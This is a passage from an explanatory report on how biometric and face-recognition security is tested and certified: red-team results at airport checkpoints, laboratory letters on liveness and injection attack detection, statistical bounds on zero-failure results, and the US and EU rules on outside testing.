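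The findings were secret in both 2015 and 2025, so secrecy from the public does not explain the different responses. In 2015 the people in charge of the checkpoints could read the findings. If CBS News's account is right, the 2025 restrictions kept the information from TSA's leaders for months while the policy stayed in place. Withholding it from them is hard to justify as protection against terrorists.

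An agency can report whether anyone is addressing an attack without disclosing how the attack works. The public summary of the covert tests of identity checks reports three findings and six recommendations, one of which TSA rejected. Two recommendations remain unresolved. Members of Congress can use these numbers to ask about the rejected recommendation, while a smuggler would learn almost nothing from them.

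Researchers who find a software flaw usually report it privately to the manufacturer and publish after a fix or an agreed deadline, which puts pressure on a slow manufacturer. The deadline is harder to set for airport scanners, because replacing or upgrading thousands of machines may take years and publication would expose them all in the meantime.

### When an attack fails

A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, even if the tester was a beginner, but a failed attack may mean either that the system is strong or that the tester was unskilled, rushed or unlucky.

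Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50% chance that its gate has a serious weakness. An expert team with a month to spend would find such a weakness 80% of the time, and a junior tester with one day would find it 10% of the time. After a failed test, the chance that the weakness is there is:

Expert team: (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%

Junior tester: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 47%

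A junior tester and an experienced one might both report "no serious weakness found", but the junior tester's result barely changes the odds that a serious weakness exists. A useful report should therefore include who the testers were, how long they worked, what they knew about the system, which routes they tried, how many attempts they made and what they did not try. If they failed to get a mask past the camera but had no time to attack the data feed, they have not shown whether the system can resist injected video.

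DHS told CBS News that TSA had conducted more than 1,000 red-team tests in the past year. An outsider can't judge whether that is reassuring without knowing how many attempts succeeded, what the testers tried and how skilled they were.

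## What does a third-party certificate prove, and what does the law require?

A bank or office manager choosing a face recognition system can rarely afford to hire a red team for every product, so most buyers rely on a certificate or letter from a laboratory. The value of that document depends on who commissioned the test, what the testers attacked and which version of the software they had.

### Who tests whom

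Usually the vendor chooses a laboratory, pays it and supplies the software. The laboratory runs the test and writes a letter of confirmation, which the vendor can publish or keep private. An accreditation body checks that the laboratory is competent, normally against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. In the United States, NIST does this through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP).

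A certification scheme adds a party between the laboratory and the buyer. Under the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), an accredited laboratory tests the product and FIDO decides whether to certify it. In 2017 FIDO changed its draft requirements so that laboratories report to FIDO instead of the vendor, which should make it harder for vendors to hide unfavourable results.

An accreditation covers only the services on the laboratory's published list. The Australian laboratory BixeLab holds NVLAP accreditation, but NVLAP does not accredit tests of injection attack detection (IAD) against the European specification. BixeLab therefore describes such tests as "in close alignment" with the specification, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance*. A buyer who sees an accreditation number at the top of a laboratory's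 letter could easily assume the accreditation covers the test described below.

The people who write the standards often sell tests or products. According to *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025), Kévin Carta edited the European specification on injection attacks and directs CLR Labs, a laboratory that evaluates products against it. One of the editors of FIDO's requirements works for iProov, which holds a FIDO certificate. This overlap is understandable because few other people know the attacks well enough to write the rules, but it means the rules come from people with a commercial interest in them.

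Government evaluations such as the Remote Identity Validation Rally put every product through the same attacks and publish all the scores, good and bad, under aliases. They are better than vendors' letters for comparing products, but they are infrequent and cover only vendors that volunteer. Buyers can also insist on their own test. The ethical hacking firm Citadelo spent 16 days attacking identity-checking software from the vendor Innovatrics because a customer wanted independent proof, according to Biometric Update's *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation*. The testers had no source code or internal documents, and they did not get a fake past the liveness check.

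### What each standard covers

| Instrument | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | How to measure and report the errors of presentation attack detection (PAD) | A pass mark, and injection attacks |
| CEN/TS 18099 | How to test IAD, including wrongful rejection of genuine users | Presentation attacks, and cryptographic hardware |
| FIDO biometric certifications | Matching and PAD, with pass marks; injection for remote face verification | Whether an identity document is authentic, which has its own FIDO certificate |
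| Common Criteria, with ISO/IEC 19989-3 | Whether PAD resists an attacker of a stated ability | Anything outside the product and conditions that the vendor defined for the evaluation |

ISO/IEC 30107-3 governs how to report a product's error rates but sets no limit on them, so a laboratory can follow the standard fully and find that the product detects almost nothing. The standard also leaves testers a lot of freedom. The Biometrics Security iTC (2023), a group that works on evaluation methods, complained that the relevant clause of the 2017 edition mainly defined metrics and gave little information on how to run the test. ISO published a new edition in 2023, but "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" still means little without the error rates and a list of the attacks.

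CEN, the European standards committee, published CEN/TS 18099 in November 2024. The exclusions listed in the catalogue entry for the Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), include the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, the protected chips that can hold a device's signing keys. Device attestation and signed capture depend on such keys, so a certificate may give no assurance about the part of the product that matters most to a careful buyer.

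The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, was still a working draft in mid-2026. Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* reports that Chris Allgrove of the test laboratory Ingenium expected it to take almost two more years to mature. The vendor Paravision has proposed a discussion group on gaps in how the industry defines and evaluates injection attacks, which suggests that basic terms are not settled.

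FIDO runs one programme for the biometric part of sign-in devices and another for remote face verification, in which software compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document. Since 2021 its requirements have set two limits on the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), 15% at Level 1 and 7% at Level 2. These limits are lenient. If a product only just meets the Level 2 limit for some kind of spoof, an attacker who makes five independent attempts with that spoof has a 30% chance of getting in (1 − 0.93^5). At the Level 1 limit, the chance is 56%.

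In 2026 FIDO tightened its requirements for face verification. Biometric Update reported from a FIDO conference that version 5.0 requires more test subjects at Level 2 and lower false acceptance and false rejection rates, to align more closely with NIST's guidelines. The table of contents of the FIDO Alliance's 2024 edition lists a section on injection for face verification only. Allgrove says FIDO has also added injection attack detection (IAD) to the programme for sign-in devices.

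Common Criteria is an older and more general framework for evaluating security products. The vendor states what its product protects and against whom, a laboratory tries to prove the claim false, and a national body issues the certificate. ISO/IEC 19989-3 adapts this method to PAD. CLR Labs used that standard together with ISO/IEC 30107-3 when it renewed Innovatrics's Level 2 liveness certificate.

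### Time, skill and money

Common Criteria evaluators rate an attack by how long it takes, how skilled the attacker must be, how much the attacker must know about the product, how much access is needed and what equipment is used. They give each factor points, and the total is the attack potential. A product passes at a given level if the evaluators find no working attack with that potential or less. Printing a photo from social media scores close to zero, while a custom mask that takes a specialist weeks to make scores much higher.

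Laboratories use the same idea for their PAD levels. BixeLab's Level 3 covers attacks that take a lot of effort, skill and resources, according to Biometric Update's *Latest round of BixeLab biometrics evaluations include Level 3 PAD, IAD tests*. For injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099 has three levels called Basic, Substantial and High. The specification separates the method of attack, such as a virtual camera, from the fake image or video it delivers. A test equivalent to High involves at least three methods, at least 15 kinds of fake and 30 person-days of work, according to a letter from Ingenium.

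The same level number can mean different things at different laboratories. That Ingenium test is the laboratory's Level 2, whereas BixeLab's Level 2 corresponds to Substantial. FaceTec, a vendor, lists a BixeLab test with 48 injection attacks under "Level 5". A buyer who ranked products by these numbers would put that test above an Ingenium Level 4 evaluation that lasted 40 days.

A level based on time also reflects the work of the first attacker better than that of later ones. If finding a way past a liveness check takes 60 days, a product tested for 30 days may pass. But whoever finds the method can sell it, and later attackers may then need only an afternoon each.

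There is no settled scale yet for rating the attack potential of adversarial inputs. BSI's *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology* announces a proposed standard, ISO/IEC 25959, that would define a table of attack potential for image recognition, including face recognition and video surveillance. A current certificate for presentation attack detection (PAD) or injection attack detection (IAD) is therefore little evidence that a system resists adversarial patterned glasses, unless the laboratory tested them.

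### No successes in 300 attempts

Most published letters report that no attack succeeded. Suppose each attack has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest *p* that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. With 300 attempts, the bound is 1%. If the true success rate were 1%, a test of 300 attacks would still record no successes about one time in 20.

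| Evaluation | Attacks, none successful | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| FaceTec, injection (BixeLab) | 48 | 6% |
| HyperVerge, physical spoofs (BixeLab) | 150 | 2% |
| HyperVerge, injection (BixeLab) | 630 | 0.5% |
| FaceTec, physical spoofs at Levels 1 and 2 | 2,100 | 0.14% |

The figures for HyperVerge, an Indian identity company, come from Biometric Update's *HyperVerge passes BixeLab IAD and Level 3 PAD evaluations*. Vendors can advertise any of these results as 100% detection, but the first bound is more than 40 times the last.

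By the same rule, supporting a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free comparisons between different people. This is probably why FIDO's 2017 drafts set a minimum of 245 subjects, since comparing each with every other once gives 245 × 244 / 2, or 29,890 comparisons. BixeLab tested the IDVerse matcher on 246 pairs of images and found no false matches or false non-matches. If it compared everyone with everyone else, it had 30,135 comparisons between different people, just enough to support an FMR of 1 in 10,000. Even then, that FMR is generous, because comparisons among the same 246 faces are not independent. BixeLab also had only 246 comparisons between images of the same person, so the false non-match rate (FNMR) could be as high as 1.2%.

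### Idemia's 900 attempts

In October 2026 BixeLab tested the injection defences of WebCapture 3.38, a software kit from Idemia Public Security that other companies build into their own services. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports 900 attempts at Level 2, no successful attack, and two errors in 300 genuine transactions. He does not say whether the 900 attempts include the 300.

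Idemia's 900 tests probably include some genuine transactions. Five months earlier, another vendor, Aware (2026), announced that BixeLab had observed no successful attacks "across 900 test scenarios", which its list of highlights divides into 600 attacks and 300 genuine transactions. If BixeLab used the same plan for Idemia, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.5%, not the 0.33% that 900 attacks would give. Aware's own bound is uncertain too, because its announcement later mentions only 300 injection attacks, which would raise the bound to 1%.

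This difference matters less than the lack of independence between attacks. BixeLab attacked Aware's software with ten kinds of fake and four delivery methods, which makes at most 40 combinations. Software that recognises a particular virtual camera will probably recognise it every time, so the tester learns little more from 15 repeats of one combination than from the first few. If each combination always succeeds or always fails, 600 attacks amount to only 40 trials, and the bound rises to about 7%. That bound still does not cover combinations the laboratory never tried.

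The result for genuine users is easier to interpret. Two errors in 300 is a bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) of 0.7%, and the true rate could be as high as 2.1%. That is low enough for most uses, if the test subjects and their phones were similar to the customers and their phones.

### Forty days against iProov

Ingenium spent 40 days trying to establish a working injection attack against iProov's Dynamic Liveness and found none, according to SecurityBrief's *iProov tech earns top rating for injection attack defence* (2026). The evaluation, announced in February 2026, found a BPCER of 1.3%. Ingenium says its Level 4 goes beyond CEN's High level, with a longer period of active testing and more complex attacks.

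The published accounts do not give the number of attempts, so nobody can calculate a 3/*n* bound. But the number would not be very informative, because testers who search for a single way in, as in a penetration test, have to be judged by their skill and time. For a buyer worried about a determined attacker, 40 days of such testing is probably better evidence than several hundred repetitions from a fixed list. It is weaker evidence that the system would resist a group that works for six months or has a tool the laboratory lacked.

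A letter also leaves out earlier failures. A vendor that fails may improve its product and then pass, as it should, or it may just retake the test until it passes. If a product's true miss rate were 1%, each test of 300 independent attacks would have about a 5% chance of recording no misses. A vendor who took ten such tests without changing the product would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one letter that reports no misses.

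### When a pass does not carry over

The testers and the operator may use different phones. In 2020 the American laboratory iBeta spent eight days testing the PAD in version 3.10 of Idemia's kit on a single iPhone 8, and did not test the matcher (iBeta, 2020). A web service has to handle far more variety. Biometric Update's *Unissey upgrades biometric IAD certification from CLR Labs to High level* quotes an executive of the vendor Unissey, who calls the web's mix of devices, browsers and operating systems "extremely fragmented" and says that this gives attackers more to aim at. A certificate can also cover less than the product's name suggests. For example, CLR Labs certified Innovatrics's kit for Apple phones, but an attacker can choose an Android phone.

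The threshold in use may also differ from the one tested. A vendor has an incentive to submit a strict setting to a laboratory that mainly counts missed attacks, and an operator may later relax it, so that the letter no longer describes the product as it is run.

Passing a test against one type of attack also does not show that a system resists another. Aware's software stopped every injection attack in testing at BixeLab, but the company's passive system missed the threshold for physical spoofs (presentation attacks) in the government rally. The two results do not conflict, because CEN/TS 18099 excludes presentation attacks.

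A certificate applies to the software version that was tested, and later versions may behave differently. BixeLab's *Letter of Confirmation* (2025) for FaceTec names mobile version 9.7.83 and web version 9.7.76. A later version may contain a retrained model, which can miss a mask that the old one caught, and the letter is no evidence either way. Idemia's kit went from version 3.10 in iBeta's test to 3.38 in BixeLab's, so iBeta's 2020 letter is little evidence about the newer version. The software may also change without a new version number. Innovatrics says that it weighs the signals from the phone on its own server, which keeps them away from the attacker but also means that the decision rule could change while the app stays the same.

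Requiring a full new test after every update would be a mistake, because it would give vendors a reason to delay security fixes. A shorter retest with a stored set of attacks, plus a few new ones, would catch most weaknesses that an update introduces by accident. FIDO said in 2024 that its face verification programme would eventually have recertification rules, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program*.

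### What NIST requires of online identity checks

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) cover people who use US government systems over a network. They apply to a selfie check for an online benefits account but not to a face gate in the lobby of a federal building.

For identity proofing, the process of establishing who a new user is, the guidelines require a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 or better and independent evaluation of the biometrics. Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* reports that Section 3.14 of the identity proofing volume also contains a requirement on injection attacks.

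FaceTec, which sells PAD, objected that the second public draft required PAD for identity proofing but only recommended it for later sign-ins, where the suggested IAPAR was below 15%. The objection is still reasonable, because an attacker who cannot enrol a false face may try to sign in with a copy of a real one.

Under NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, a provider must have a policy for telling the organisations that rely on it about service changes, including new biometric algorithms. It must also monitor whether its fraud controls still work. Independent tests of those controls, such as red-team exercises, are recommended but not required. NIST does not certify identity services, but the Kantara Initiative, an industry body, certifies them against criteria based on NIST's guidelines.

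### The EU AI Act and the selfie exemption

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and protect the system against outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, this protection must cover attacks that use poisoned training data, tampered models or adversarial examples. The article sets no numerical limits, so the appropriate error rate may depend on the use.

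Whether Article 15 applies to a face recognition system depends on what the system is for. Remote biometric identification, such as a watch-list camera in a station, is on the Act's high-risk list. Biometric verification, whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, is exempt from that entry. The Act's recitals give unlocking a device and getting security access to premises as examples. Article 15 therefore normally doesn't apply to a gate that compares an employee with her own reference, even if the gate is the only protection for a laboratory that holds pathogens. The list reflects the danger a system poses to people's rights, which is a poor measure of how much an attacker would gain by fooling it.

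Providers of remote identification systems can assess themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request, or common specifications adopted by the Commission. If these do not exist, or the provider applies them only in part, a notified body, which is an outside assessor designated by a member state, must assess the system. CEN/TS 18099 is a technical specification and does not count as a harmonised standard. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

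None of this applied yet in December 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this part of the list, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, so vendors have some reason to sell before that date and avoid major design changes afterwards.

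The AI Act's high-risk list has no separate entry for weapon detection, so a school's scanner will usually fall outside it. Airport baggage scanners come under EU aviation security law. The AI Act's requirements do not apply to them directly, but the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes the technical rules for such equipment.

Identity-proofing rules can require an outside laboratory to test a selfie check even when the check is exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties. ETSI 119 461, a standard from the European telecommunications standards body, requires injection testing. For its "Extended" level, which qualified trust service providers must meet, a product needs CEN/TS 18099 at the High level, according to Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection*. The vendor Veridas argues that banks will need the same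 testing to comply with new anti-money-laundering rules from 10 July 2027, as Biometric Update's *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow* reports. Veridas already has the certificate and predicts that few rivals will get one in time, so a bank should check the claim with its regulator.

### High-impact AI in US agencies

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to start testing such systems before use, assessing their impact, monitoring them, training their operators and giving affected people a way to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants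 a waiver.

The memorandum calls for an independent review, but the reviewer can work for the same agency if they were not involved in developing the system. The memorandum does not require a laboratory test or bind private companies.

| System | Is an outside test compulsory? |
|---|---|
| Selfie check for a US federal online service | Yes, for the biometrics; only recommended for the wider fraud controls |
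| Selfie check by an EU provider at ETSI's "Extended" level | Yes |
| Watch-list camera in the EU, from December 2027 | Only if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications |
| Face gate at a private office in the EU | Not under the AI Act |
| High-impact AI in a US agency | No; a separate reviewer inside the agency is enough |

### Should outside testing be compulsory?

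Buyers cannot see how well a liveness check works, and the people harmed when it fails are often not the buyers. When a fraudster opened accounts at a Dutch bank in other people's names, those people had no say in which software the bank had bought. Voluntary testing does not solve this, because vendors publish only their passes. When the government gave 12 passive PAD systems the same test, only one met the threshold for missed attacks, which readers of vendors' letters would not have expected. A compulsory test would at least remove the worst products from sale.

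The objection to a compulsory certificate is that passing the test would soon become the goal. Vendors would train their detectors on the laboratory's list of attacks, which would always be a few years behind the ones criminals use, and operators would stop checking for weaknesses once they had the certificate. Laboratories that depend on vendors' fees would have a reason to test leniently. Small vendors might also leave the market, and if the remaining vendors used the same supplier's model, a single attack could work on all their systems.

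These are good arguments against trusting a certificate too much, but not against requiring the test. Most of the problems come from letting the vendor choose the laboratory, see all the attacks in advance and decide whether to publish. A regulator could assign the laboratory, keep some of the attacks secret and publish every result with the number of attempts for each kind of attack. It would still have to base the pass mark on the kind of attack the system resists least well, rather than on the average across all kinds.

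A buyer can get some of this by contract, without waiting for a law. It can ask for the full test report instead of the letter, including the exact version tested, the threshold and the attempts for each type of attack. It can also ask for notice before the model changes, and pay for a few days of testing on its own phones or at its own gate, at the threshold it will use.
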